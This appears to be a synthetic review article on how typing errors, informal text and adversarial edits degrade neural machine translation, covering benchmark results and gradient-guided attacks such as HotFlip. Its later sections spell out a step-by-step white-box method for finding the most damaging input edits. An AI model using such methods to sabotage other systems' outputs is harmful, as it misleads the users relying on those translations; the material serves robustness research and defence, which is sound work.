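# Adversarial and noise robustness of neural machine translation and sequence-to-sequence models

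## What is a sequence-to-sequence model, and how can its input be disturbed?

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that takes one text as input and produces another. Machine translation is its standard use and the subject of most research on its failures, but it can also summarise an article, answer a question or turn a request in English into a database query. The input text is called the source. A model is robust if its output stays good when the source contains typing errors, informal spellings or edits chosen to harm the output.

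Small changes to the input can badly damage a translation. Heigold, Neumann and van Genabith (2017), in *How Robust Are Character-Based Word Embeddings in Tagging and MT*, gave Google Translate an English sentence about paying for a meal by card and got a perfect German translation. After they swapped a few neighbouring letters, the system translated "mneu" (for "menu") as the non-word "Mneu" and "no" (for "on") as "nicht", the German for "not". Translation systems have improved greatly since then, but Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, still listed non-standard input among the weaknesses of the best systems at WMT, the yearly conference where translation systems compete on fresh texts.

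### How the model translates

The source text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A neural network computes with numbers, so the model has learned a vector, or row of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary (512 numbers in a typical 2017 model). Replacing each token with its vector turns the source into a sequence of vectors.

The encoder, the first half of the network, turns each word's vector into a new one that also reflects the words around it. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) proposed an encoder in which each new vector carries information about the whole source sentence, with most weight on the words near its own. A misspelling in one place can therefore shift the vectors of correctly spelled words elsewhere in the sentence.

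The decoder, the second half, writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given the source and given the tokens it has written so far. If x is the source and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the translation, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

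So a wrong word early on becomes part of the evidence for every later word.

Attention connects the encoder and decoder. Before producing each word, the network computes a score for every source position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. Bahdanau and colleagues give the example of "the man", which their model translated into French as "l'homme". "The" could become "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the word that follows. The model put weight on both "the" and "man" and chose correctly. An error in the noun can therefore also make the model choose the wrong article.

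Choosing the most probable token at every step can leave only poor ways to continue the translation, so most translation systems use beam search. In the version described in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), the program keeps a small number of partial translations, extends each with every possible next word, and discards all but the most probable results. It repeats this until the remaining translations reach an end-of-sentence marker.

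These early models were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which keeps the encoder and decoder but builds both from layers of attention instead of recurrence, so any source position can draw directly on any other. It still writes its output word by word. Nearly all later models in this field are based on the Transformer.

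### Families of translator

The earliest neural translation models learn a single language pair. Each model starts with random parameters and trains only on sentences paired with their translations. Vaswani and colleagues used about 4.5 million pairs for English to German. Any ability such a model has to handle misspelled text must come from its training pairs, which are mostly edited prose.

Multilingual translation models use one network for many languages. *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu* (2026), which presents a translation model for an Amazonian language, cites No Language Left Behind, which covers 200 languages, and Omnilingual MT, which covers 1,600.

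T5-style models keep the encoder and decoder but are first pretrained on large amounts of general text. Developers then train them further to produce text for particular tasks, such as translation and summarisation. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, notes that decoder-only models have since largely replaced T5-style models for general purposes.

A decoder-only large language model, such as those of the GPT series, has no separate encoder. The user writes an instruction and pastes in the source text, and the model continues with a translation. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the vector for a misspelled word contains no information from the words that follow. This may not hurt the translation, because the model can draw on the whole source by the time it writes the first translated word. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang,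 Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field switched from encoder-decoders to decoder-only models without a rigorous comparison, and compares the two at sizes from roughly 150 million to 8 billion parameters. After training on tasks phrased as instructions, the encoder-decoders did about as well as the decoder-only models, and sometimes better.

In practice, large language models now dominate machine translation. Most of the 36 entries at WMT in 2025 used one, usually after further training, and the best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model. Users of these models can also use more elaborate decoding methods than beam search. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to write a series of candidate translations, then had language models compare them in pairs and vote.

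### What a typing error does to a word

Early neural translation models had vocabularies of whole words. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the 30,000 most frequent words of each language and replaced every other word with a single unknown-word marker. Such a model receives the same marker for the misspelling "doctro" as for a rare surname.

*Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) handles rare words by splitting them into subword tokens with a procedure called byte pair encoding. The procedure starts from single characters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare words stay in pieces. In the paper's toy example, the training words are "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The procedure learns the pieces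 "low" and "er" from them, so it can represent "lower" as "low" + "er" even though that word wasn't in the training text.

That works because the pieces mean something, but a typing error usually produces pieces that don't. "Doctor" is common enough to be a single token in many vocabularies. "Doctro" is not, so the tokenizer, the program that cuts up the text, has to build it from smaller tokens. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's tokenizer splits it into "doct" + "ro" and Llama 3.2's into "do" + "ct" + "ro". The model then receives two or three vectors that it learned from unrelated words, instead of the one it learned from thousands of sentences about doctors.

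The pieces also depend on the exact typo. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", which is normally one token. Without its "p" it becomes "de" + "vel" + "oment", and with a stray "f" it becomes "dev" + "elf" + "op" + "ment". Learning to handle one of these misspellings does not teach a model to handle the other. Very common errors may cause less trouble, since a tokenizer built from web text full of "teh" may well give "teh" its own token.

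A misspelling can do damage by changing how a word is split into tokens, but also by turning it into a different word. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers and tested them on simple multiple-choice questions, clean and altered. They did not test translation, so the figures are only a guide. With typing errors, missing spaces and similar noise, the models lost on average 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in the four other languages. The model that reads raw bytes lost 14% and 18%. This is a smaller advantage than we would expect if splitting caused most of the harm, because a typo changes only a byte or two of that model's input and leaves the rest of the word alone. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week also made six of the fourteen models fail, even though both words are whole tokens.

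### Noise and attacks

A perturbation is any change to the source before the model reads it. Perturbations differ in where the change comes from, and one invented sentence can illustrate every kind.

| Kind | Source | Origin of the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The doctor will call on Monday. | |
| Synthetic noise | The doctro will call no Monday. | A program swapped neighbouring letters at random |
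| Natural noise | the docter will call on mon | A person in a hurry typed it |
| Adversarial perturbation | The doctor will clal on Monday. | A search tried many edits and kept the most harmful one |

Synthetic noise comes from applying a rule to clean text. Heigold and colleagues used three rules: swapping adjacent letters with a fixed probability at each position, replacing random characters with other characters, and scrambling all the letters of a word except the first and last. The test in *BPE-Dropout* (2019), a paper on varying how words split during training, gave each word a 10% chance of having one character removed, inserted or substituted. With synthetic noise, the experimenter can set the amount of noise and knows what the clean sentence was. However, people do not make mistakes uniformly at random. Replacing one letter of "doctor" with another gives 150 possible misspellings,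 and only a handful of them are common in real writing.

Natural noise consists of errors and informal spellings that people actually produced. They write "docter" because it sounds right, or leave out accents because the keyboard lacks them. For the 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues collected conversations from the social network Mastodon and chose threads that looked unedited. Such text is realistic, but it is harder to tell why a translation of it is bad, since the cause may be the spelling, the slang or the topic. Software that produces the translator's input also adds errors. In the same contest, the hardest texts were automatic transcripts of speech, probably because the speech recogniser made mistakes.

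Adversarial perturbations are found by searching for the change that harms the output most. They can look like ordinary typing errors, since anybody might type "clal" by accident. Testing with random noise estimates the damage from a typical error, whereas an attacker looks for something near the worst case. The search space can be tiny. Swapping one pair of neighbouring letters within a word turns the example sentence into only 17 different sentences, so an attacker could try them all.

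An attacker who sends in each version and reads the translation that comes back is making a black-box attack, which needs only the model's outputs. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters or gradients. The gradient shows how the chance of an error would change if the vector for a given word moved slightly in any direction. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, used it to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position without running the model on each. One of their searches, restricted to swapped letters, changed the French "Pourquoi" (why) into "Puorquoi". Other attacks have a more specific aim. A targeted keyword attack on the example sentence might look for an edit that makes the German word for "lawyer" appear in the translation. In every case the edit should preserve the meaning of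 the source, since a change in meaning could itself justify a different translation.

All of these disturb the source at the moment of translation, unlike noise in the training data. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) studied that kind of noise in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* by mixing faulty sentence pairs into a clean training set.

### Scoring the damage

Researchers usually measure the effect of a perturbation by translating the same test sentences with and without it, then scoring both outputs against a human translation, called the reference. Most of the numbers reported in this field are differences between two such scores.

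BLEU, the oldest of the common scores, counts how many of the output's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the output is too short. It runs from 0 to 100. The Transformer of 2017 scored 28.4 from English to German, just over 2 points above the best earlier systems, which was a clear advance. BLEU counts only exact matches. If the reference for the example sentence is "Der Arzt ruft am Montag an", a system that writes "Der Doktor ruft am Montag an" has translated it correctly, while one that writes "Der Anwalt ruft am Montag an" has turned the doctor into a lawyer. Both get the same BLEU score, because each has one word that the reference lacks, in the same place.

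The chrF score compares sequences of characters instead, so an output with the right word in the wrong grammatical form still gets partial credit, which is useful for languages with many word endings. But it too is based only on spelling. In the example, the translation with "Anwalt" (lawyer) gets the higher chrF score because "Anwalt" begins and ends with the same letters as "Arzt" (doctor).

COMET is a neural network trained on human quality judgments. It takes the source, the output and the reference, and predicts how a person would rate the translation. It can therefore credit "Doktor" and penalise "Anwalt". It is harder to say in advance what COMET will miss, because its score is itself a model's prediction. *North Small Translate* (2026), an account of a translation model from the company Cohere, reports that xCOMET, a later version, and similar learned scores no longer track human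 ratings well. For example, in the 2025 contest, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) combined several learned scores with ratings from language models, and the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair. Professional annotators then placed it considerably lower.

This problem affects robustness tests somewhat less than contests between systems. Robustness tests mostly compare the same system's scores on clean and noisy text, and a metric biased towards the system on clean text will probably be biased towards it on noisy text too, so the biases tend to cancel. They may not cancel completely, because noise can lead to outputs unlike any in the human-rated data used to train the metric.

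## How much did misspelled text damage early neural translation?

Frequent misspellings made the neural translators of 2017 almost useless. Swapping two letters in about half the words of a German text cut a leading system's score from 34 BLEU to 3, and doing so in one word out of twenty cut it by about 4 points. These systems are now obsolete. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, describe large language models as impressively robust to informal user text even without special training.

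### The hope for character models

Some researchers expected models that read single characters to cope with misspellings, since a typing error leaves most of a word's letters in place. Zhao and Zhang (2016), in *An Efficient Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, wrote that their model could translate a misspelled word "like human beings". *Fully Character-Level Neural Machine Translation without Explicit Segmentation* (2016), which introduced a system called char2char, gives an example in which the German for "Why should we not be friends?" contains two typing errors, "solltne" for "sollten" and "nich" for "nicht". Char2char translated the sentence correctly, while a model that read subword tokens dropped the "not" and produced "Why are we to be friends?"

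Heigold and colleagues compared the two kinds of input on a full test set of German news. They trained one model to read subword tokens and another to read characters, then scored the English output in BLEU:

| Noise in the German source | Subword input | Character input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped, 5% chance at each position | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Letters replaced at random, 5% chance each | 16.1 | 21.7 |
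| Inner letters of each word scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |

A 5% chance of error per letter damages roughly one word in four if words average six letters. At that rate, the character model lost about half as much translation quality as the subword model when letters were swapped, and somewhat more than half as much when letters were replaced. Scrambling the letters ruined both models' translations.

The same noise did less harm to an easier task. Heigold and colleagues trained a character-based model to label each word of an English text with its grammatical category, and its accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80% when all the words were scrambled. Labelling is easier because the model only has to identify a word as, say, a plural noun, while a translation model has to identify which noun it is.

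### Three systems, five kinds of noise

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, ran a broader test on TED talks, which they translated into English from French, German and Czech. They used three systems:

- Char2char reads and writes single characters. Belinkov and Bisk used existing models for German and Czech.
- Nematus, a toolkit behind several top contest entries, reads and writes subword tokens. Here too they used existing German and Czech models.
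- CharCNN computes a vector for each source word from its letters, using a network that scans six letters at a time, and writes whole words. Belinkov and Bisk trained it themselves for all three languages, on 122,000 to 235,000 sentences of TED talks each.

They then damaged the source in four synthetic ways. Two were close to those of Heigold and colleagues: one swap per word, so "noise" becomes "nosie", and a scramble of the inner letters ("nisoe"), called a middle scramble below. A full scramble shuffles the whole word ("iones"). A keyboard typo replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide"). Swaps and middle scrambles leave words of fewer than four letters alone. For natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk inserted misspellings that people had really made. The BLEU scores were:

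| Language and system | Clean | Natural errors | Keyboard typo | Swap | Middle scramble | Full scramble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 17.42 | 8.26 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 |
| German, charCNN | 34.79 | 14.02 | 6.40 | 9.25 | 8.37 | 1.02 |
| German, char2char | 29.97 | 12.68 | 2.96 | 5.68 | 5.46 | 0.28 |
| German, Nematus | 34.22 | 10.68 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 5.16 | 0.29 |
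| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 10.20 | 7.13 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 1.50 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 11.42 | 2.88 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 0.25 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 11.88 | 1.41 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 0.66 |

Every system lost more than half its score under every kind of noise. On German text with swapped letters, charCNN kept 27% of its clean score, char2char 19% and Nematus 10%. This is further evidence that reading text as characters helps, though charCNN also had the advantage of training on TED talks.

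These noise levels are very high, however. In the German test set, full scrambling altered 76.7% of the tokens (here words and punctuation marks), swaps 51.1% and natural errors 37.8%. Keyboard typos affect every word, including short ones, so they must have altered about as many tokens as full scrambling did. This probably explains why the table shows keyboard typos doing more damage on German than scrambling the middles of words, even though one wrong letter leaves most of each word readable. Scrambling only the middles leaves short words such as "der", "in" and "zu" unchanged.

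Belinkov and Bisk also tried lighter doses on the German text. Their figures for Nematus show a fairly steady decline:

| Noise | Share of tokens altered | BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 34.22 |
| Natural errors | 3.7% | 31.27 |
| Swaps | 5.2% | 29.86 |
| Full scramble | 7.7% | 27.16 |
| Natural errors | 18.8% | 20.44 |
| Swaps | 20.6% | 17.91 |
| Full scramble | 23.2% | 15.73 |

At low noise levels, Nematus lost between 0.8 and 0.9 BLEU for each percent of tokens altered, whatever the type of noise. The way a word was misspelled therefore hardly mattered. We would expect this if nearly any misspelling breaks a word into pieces that the model can't use.

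In the large table, Nematus scored much higher on natural errors than on swaps (10.68 against 3.39), mostly because the natural errors altered fewer words. With swaps in about 38% of the tokens, the same share as the natural errors, it would have scored roughly 8.5. At equal rates, then, natural errors were only slightly easier to translate than swaps.

The advantage of character-based models also depends on how much of the text is misspelled. Char2char scored 4 points below Nematus on clean German and lost less with each error, but it overtook Nematus only once swaps or natural errors had altered about a fifth of the tokens.

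### Copying, repetition and invention

Around 2003, a paragraph circulated online about a supposed Cambridge study, which had found that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last are in place. The paragraph was scrambled in this way, and most people could read it. Belinkov and Bisk gave their systems a German version, which begins "Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrdige Unievrstit". They also gave it to a German speaker, who had never seen the original but translated it without trouble.

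The systems failed in different ways. Nematus mostly copied the misspelled German, with a few English words mixed in. Its output begins "Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrant Unievrstilt splashed it kenie Rlloe". Training text contains many names that are the same in both languages, so a subword model learns to copy strings it can't translate, which is probably what happened here.

Char2char produced a repetitive sentence in which Cambridge University is one of the most important features of Cambridge University, which is one of the most important features of Cambridge University. CharCNN also identified the university, but then produced unrelated text about "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling" and "a strong cap".

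A reader who knows no German could see at once that the copied version had failed. The invented version is also nonsense, but it uses English words in roughly English order, and the reader can't tell from it which parts of the source the system translated correctly.

### Errors that people really make

Belinkov and Bisk had no collection of misspelled sentences with translations, so they made one from lists of known errors. The French errors came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. The German ones came from Wikipedia revisions and from texts by language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. Wherever a word in the TED talks appeared on the list for its language, they replaced it with one of its recorded misspellings, chosen at random.

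The errors are therefore natural, but the sentences containing them are unrealistic, because no ordinary writer misspells two words in five and a rare misspelling was as likely to appear as a common one. The German list had only 1,344 words, yet these made up 40% of the words in the test set, so the errors must have fallen mostly on very common words.

Belinkov and Bisk tested whether a spell checker could repair the damage. They ran the texts through Google Translate with and without the natural errors. They then corrected the misspelled versions with Google's spell checker, always accepting its first suggestion, and translated them again.

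| Source language | Clean | With natural errors | After spell checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 43.3 | 16.7 | 21.4 |
| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

Spell checking recovered about a third of the loss in German and less than a fifth in French, but slightly increased the loss in Czech. Czech words have many endings, and the checker often offered a long list of possible forms, so its first suggestion was frequently wrong. Most of the French errors were wrong accents, wrong verb forms and confusions between words that sound alike. Many of these produce another correct French word, so a checker that looks at words one at a time would not flag them. The test used the checker's first suggestion, and a person choosing among the suggestions would have done better, so the test underestimates what spell checking could achieve.

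Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of the natural German errors by hand. They attributed 34% to pronunciation and 32% to missing letters. The rest included wrong verb endings, swapped letters and extra letters. With so few examples, either share could easily be off by ten points or more, but it is plausible that both causes are common. Germans pronounce a final "d" as "t", so some write "Tud" for "Tut". Others leave out the silent "h" in "erfahren" or one of the double letters in "Babysitter".

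Random swaps don't reproduce omissions or sound-based errors, because a swap only reorders a word's letters, while an omission removes letters and a sound-based error usually adds a letter that wasn't there. The keyboard rule does add new letters, but it picks them by their position on the keyboard, so on a German keyboard it would replace a "t" with an "r" or a "z", never with a "d". Sound-based errors can also turn one real word into another, as when "sieht" (sees) becomes "zieht" (pulls). These differences between synthetic and natural errors matter to anyone preparing a translation model for real users, because the models that Belinkov and Bisk trained only on synthetic noise still translated natural errors poorly.

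### Comments from Reddit

Michel and Neubig (2018), in *MTNT*, built a test from uncorrected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese. They paid professionals to translate the English comments into French and Japanese, and the French and Japanese comments into English.

To find noisy comments, Michel and Neubig removed posts by bots and posts with links, then kept English and French comments only if they contained at least one word missing from a large body of edited text. They then scored every comment with a language model trained on edited text and kept those with a very improbable line. They removed the most extreme cases, such as pictures drawn in punctuation marks. The quality of the translations varied, so they also removed poor ones by hand, which left about 1,000 test items for each direction.

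Even after this selection, the English comments had only 2.18 spelling errors per 100 words. That is about ten times the rate in a standard news test set (0.21), but far below the 38% to 77% of tokens that Belinkov and Bisk altered. The comments also had 0.56 grammatical errors, 0.29 emojis and 0.24 swear words per 100 words. The French comments had 4.6 spelling errors per 100 words, but the French spell checker appears to have counted names as errors, and it found 2.8 per 100 words even in edited news.

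Michel and Neubig tested ordinary recurrent translation models trained on parliamentary debates and news commentary. From English to French, the model scored 33.5 BLEU on news and 21.8 on Reddit comments. From French to English, the scores were 28.9 and 23.3.

Misspellings can't account for most of the larger drop. If English misspellings lowered BLEU as much as the German ones did for Nematus, 2.18 per 100 words would account for about 2 points, but the model lost almost 12. This estimate is rough because the models and languages differ and BLEU scores on different texts aren't strictly comparable. The model also mistranslated one of Michel and Neubig's examples that has no spelling errors, only an idiom and loose spoken grammar. The French comment "Moi faire la gueule dans le métro me manque, c'est grave ?" means "I miss sulking in the underground, is that bad?", but the model's translation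 began "I do not know what is going on in the metro".

Some of the lost BLEU points reflect style more than misunderstanding. For example, the model wrote "I do not" and "it is not" where the human translators had written "I don't" and "it's".

Michel and Neubig then trained the models a little further on other Reddit comments from their collection. The English-to-French score rose by 8 points to 29.7, and the French-to-English score rose by 7 points to 30.3. The translation of the comment about sulking now used a contraction but was still wrong: "I do not want to be in the metro, it's serious?"

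MTNT became a common benchmark for robustness. One of its weaknesses, which *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024) points out, is that nobody has made a corrected version of the comments, so a model's score on them can't be compared with its score on the same text without errors. *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (2021) released a test set that allows this comparison. It has 2,223 sentences that Czech users typed into a translation website, each with a corrected version and an English translation.

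The other weakness concerns the human translations. Nishimwe and colleagues left MTNT out of their study because they found no record of the instructions given to its translators. The four collections they did examine follow different policies on questions such as whether to translate "ouiii" as "yes" or "yesss", and a system can lose points for following a different policy from the translator's.

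### The contests of 2019 and 2020

The WMT conference held a separate contest on robustness in 2019, using new Reddit comments collected in the same way as MTNT. Li, Michel and colleagues (2019), in *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness*, report 23 entries from 11 teams. Naver Labs Europe won in most directions. It scored 41.4 BLEU from English to French and 47.9 from French to English, compared with 22.1 and 25.6 for the organisers' baseline. Professional translators rated its output from 1 to 100, giving averages of 75.5 and 85.3 respectively.

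Most of this improvement came from better translation in general. The entry from Charles University in Prague was a large Transformer with standard training, followed by further training on the Reddit comments in MTNT. It had no special treatment for noise, yet it came within about 3 points of the winner in both directions between English and French. Even before the training on MTNT, it scored more than 10 points above the baseline.

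Naver's team removed faulty sentence pairs from the training data, which gained more than 5 points. It also added natural-looking errors to the training sources and replaced emojis with a placeholder. Because "EVERYWHERE" and "everywhere" are different strings of tokens to a subword model, the team put the text in lower case with separate markers for capitals. Naver's system did much better than its rivals on words in capitals. The team did not measure most of these changes separately, and it also combined several models, so the final lead over Charles University can't be credited to robustness methods alone.

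The organisers of the 2020 contest gave teams no examples of the test material at first. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Specia, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes three sources of text: comments by Wikipedia editors, Reddit comments, and sentences from a collection of recorded speech. In a later round, teams could use 10,000 sentence pairs from one of these sources.

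The organisers also asked raters to flag catastrophic errors, which critically change the meaning, such as a lost negation, a wrong number or an insult that isn't in the source. Raters flagged 49% to 76% of the machine translations of Wikipedia comments, 36% to 51% of those from Reddit and 6% to 15% of those from the speech collection. These rates are surely too high, because the same raters flagged 23% of the professional human translations of the Wikipedia comments. Specia and colleagues suspect that some raters misread the instructions, for instance by flagging insults that the translator had correctly carried over. The organisers had also deliberately chosen difficult Wikipedia comments, favouring those that their own translation model seemed to get wrong.

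Only two teams, Naver and the French laboratory LIMSI, took specific steps to improve robustness. Both added synthetic noise to their training data. Naver found that the noise helped with noisy text but not with unfamiliar subject matter, and LIMSI saw no benefit. An online translation service that the organisers kept anonymous came first or joint first in BLEU on four of the five tests, and human raters put it first on two. It had no preparation for the contest, but such services train on a wide variety of text.

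The European Commission's eTranslation team built its models mainly for the news contest, but reported higher scores on the noisy tests than on the standard news test. The team concluded that varied training data had already made its models robust enough. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because the news articles may have been harder to translate.

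## How does an attacker with access to the model find the most damaging edit?

An attacker who has a copy of the model can use its gradient to estimate the effect of every possible edit at once. Trying the edits one by one would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, the six-word sentence "The doctor will call on Monday" allows about 180,000 single-word replacements and about 13.5 billion ways to replace two words. The gradient helps a great deal when the attacker wants to remove a particular word from the translation or add one to it. When the attacker wanted only a bad translation, random edits harmed 2018 translation systems almost as much as gradient-guided ones, because those systems broke easily.

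### Scoring every replacement

The attacker first needs an adversarial loss, a number that rises as the attack gets closer to its goal. If the goal is only to spoil the translation, a common choice is L = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct translation y for the input x. L is close to zero when this probability is close to one, and grows as the probability falls. Michel and colleagues used a variant that is calculated one word at a time. Given the correct translation up to that point, it rises when an edit makes the model more likely to get the next word wrong.

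L depends on the numbers in the source words' vectors. Developers train networks with backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how it would change with each parameter. If the attacker carries the procedure one step further back, it gives the gradient of L at each source word, which is one slope for every number in the word's vector. Let wᵢ be the vector of the word at position i, and w′ the vector of a possible replacement. The replacement then changes the loss by roughly

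ΔL ≈ (w′ − wᵢ) · ∇L(wᵢ)

Here ∇L(wᵢ) is the gradient at position i, and the dot means that we multiply the matching numbers and add the products. This is a first-order estimate, because it treats the loss as a straight slope. The attack goes as follows:

1. Run the model forwards on the source, then backwards from the loss, to get the gradient at every position.
2. Score every replacement at every position with the formula.
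3. Make the replacement with the highest score.
4. Start again with the edited sentence, until the attack succeeds or reaches its limit on edits.

Michel and colleagues point out that the scoring takes one matrix multiplication, which requires no more computation than the one the model already performs to score its output vocabulary.

As a toy example, suppose that word vectors have two numbers instead of 512. "Doctor" is (1, 2) with gradient (0.4, −0.6), and "call" is (3, 0) with gradient (0.1, 0.2). Increasing the first number of "doctor" raises the loss by about 0.4 per unit, and increasing the second lowers it by about 0.6 per unit. The attacker can choose from three replacements: "nurse" (1, 1), "lawyer" (2, 1) and "river" (5, 1). Replacing "doctor" with "lawyer" changes the vector by (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1), so the estimated rise in loss is 1 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.6) = 1.0. The last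 column shows the rise, also invented, that the attacker would find by running the model on each edited sentence.

| Edit | Change in vector | Estimated rise in loss | True rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| doctor → nurse | (0, −1) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| doctor → lawyer | (1, −1) | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| doctor → river | (4, −1) | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| call → nurse | (−2, 1) | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| call → lawyer | (−1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
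| call → river | (2, 1) | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The estimate correctly identifies "doctor" as the word to attack, but it ranks "river" as the best replacement when "lawyer" would do more harm. This happens because the gradient only describes the loss near the vector for "doctor", and the vector for "river" is far from it.

Several methods reduce this error. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at each position, ran the model on each, and kept the one with the best true loss. They found that a shortlist of at least 10 was critical for strong results. In the toy example, a shortlist of two would be enough to find "lawyer". One of the searches by Michel and colleagues considered only the ten words whose vectors were nearest to the original word's, partly because the estimate is more reliable at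 short range. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, scored the direction of the change and ignored its length. By that measure, "lawyer" scores 0.98 and "river" 0.74. They also limited the choice to ten words to which a language model gave a high probability in that position.

### How much the gradient adds

The estimate is crude in real models too. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that, in tests on a document retrieval model, the replacement ranked highest by the gradient was the best one only 9% of the time, though it was among the ten best 58% of the time.

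Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared gradient-guided and random replacements at the same positions. They used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that continues a text, and attacked up to 30% of the tokens in 300 passages from Wikipedia. Their loss was the average negative log-probability per token:

| Replacement tokens | Average loss |
| --- | --- |
| None (clean text) | 3.92 |
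| Random | 8.52 |
| Gradient's top choice | 8.91 |
| Best of the gradient's top 50, after running the model on each | 11.03 |

Most of the advantage over random replacement came from running the model on the shortlist. The table slightly understates the gradient's contribution, because the attack rejected any replacement that failed to raise the loss, so the top-choice version may have changed fewer tokens. But Chan and colleagues did not try a shortlist of 50 random tokens, so some of the gain from 8.91 to 11.03 may come simply from having 50 tries at each position.

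The effect on the model's writing was also smaller than one would expect from the loss. Chan and colleagues had GPT-2 continue the clean and the edited passages, and measured how much of the continuation changed. The gradient attack changed 64% of it, and random tokens changed 57%. Both gaps were in the same direction for the five other models they tested, the largest of which had about 1.5 billion parameters.

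### Spoiling a translation by changing letters

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method and used it against a program that sorts news stories by topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the Soweto township changed the program's label from world news to science and technology. The program took individual letters as input, each represented by a row of zeros with a 1 in the slot for that letter. Replacing "d" with "P" moves the 1 to another slot, so the estimated change in loss is the slope at the slot for "P" minus the slope at the slot for "d".

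Their paper also suggests why changing a single letter can have such a large effect. The model computes a vector for each word from its letters, and a misspelling's vector can be close to that of a different word. When "local" became "loral", the nearest words were "moral" and "coral".

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) then attacked translation models in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. They used charCNN models, the type Belinkov and Bisk had tested, which build word vectors from letters. They trained these models on TED talks in French, German and Czech with English translations. The attacker could replace a letter (a flip), insert one, delete one or swap two neighbours, provided the result was not a word in the model's vocabulary. This rule excludes edits such as changing "Nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), which would change the correct translation.

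To check the first-order estimate, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the best-scoring flip in every word of each German test sentence, then compared the predicted and actual rises in loss. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The estimate is good enough to find promising edits, but not to predict exactly how much damage an edit will do.

Their untargeted attack aims only to lower the quality of the translation. It makes one edit in every word and chooses all the edits from a single gradient calculation. Ebrahimi and colleagues compared it with random edits of the same type. Each cell gives the BLEU score after gradient-chosen edits, then after random ones:

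| Type of edit | French | German | Czech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip | 4.3 / 7.0 | 4.5 / 6.9 | 4.3 / 6.1 |
| Insert | 4.7 / 4.9 | 3.9 / 4.3 | 4.7 / 5.9 |
| Delete | 5.0 / 5.9 | 5.6 / 5.7 | 6.3 / 6.6 |
| Swap | 4.9 / 5.2 | 4.9 / 4.7 | 6.1 / 5.8 |

On clean text, the models scored 37.5 from French, 31.8 from German and 26.4 from Czech. Random edits had therefore already destroyed most of the translation, which left little for gradient-chosen edits to damage. In German and Czech, random swaps did slightly more damage than gradient-chosen ones. The gradient helped most with flips, where the attacker must choose a new letter from the whole alphabet. Each word allows only a few swaps, so a random one is more likely to be close to the best.

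This test is weak evidence of how the two methods would compare if the attacker could change only one or two words, because editing every word pushes both scores close to zero. Ebrahimi and colleagues themselves argue that an untargeted attack on such a brittle system is a poor way to compare attackers.

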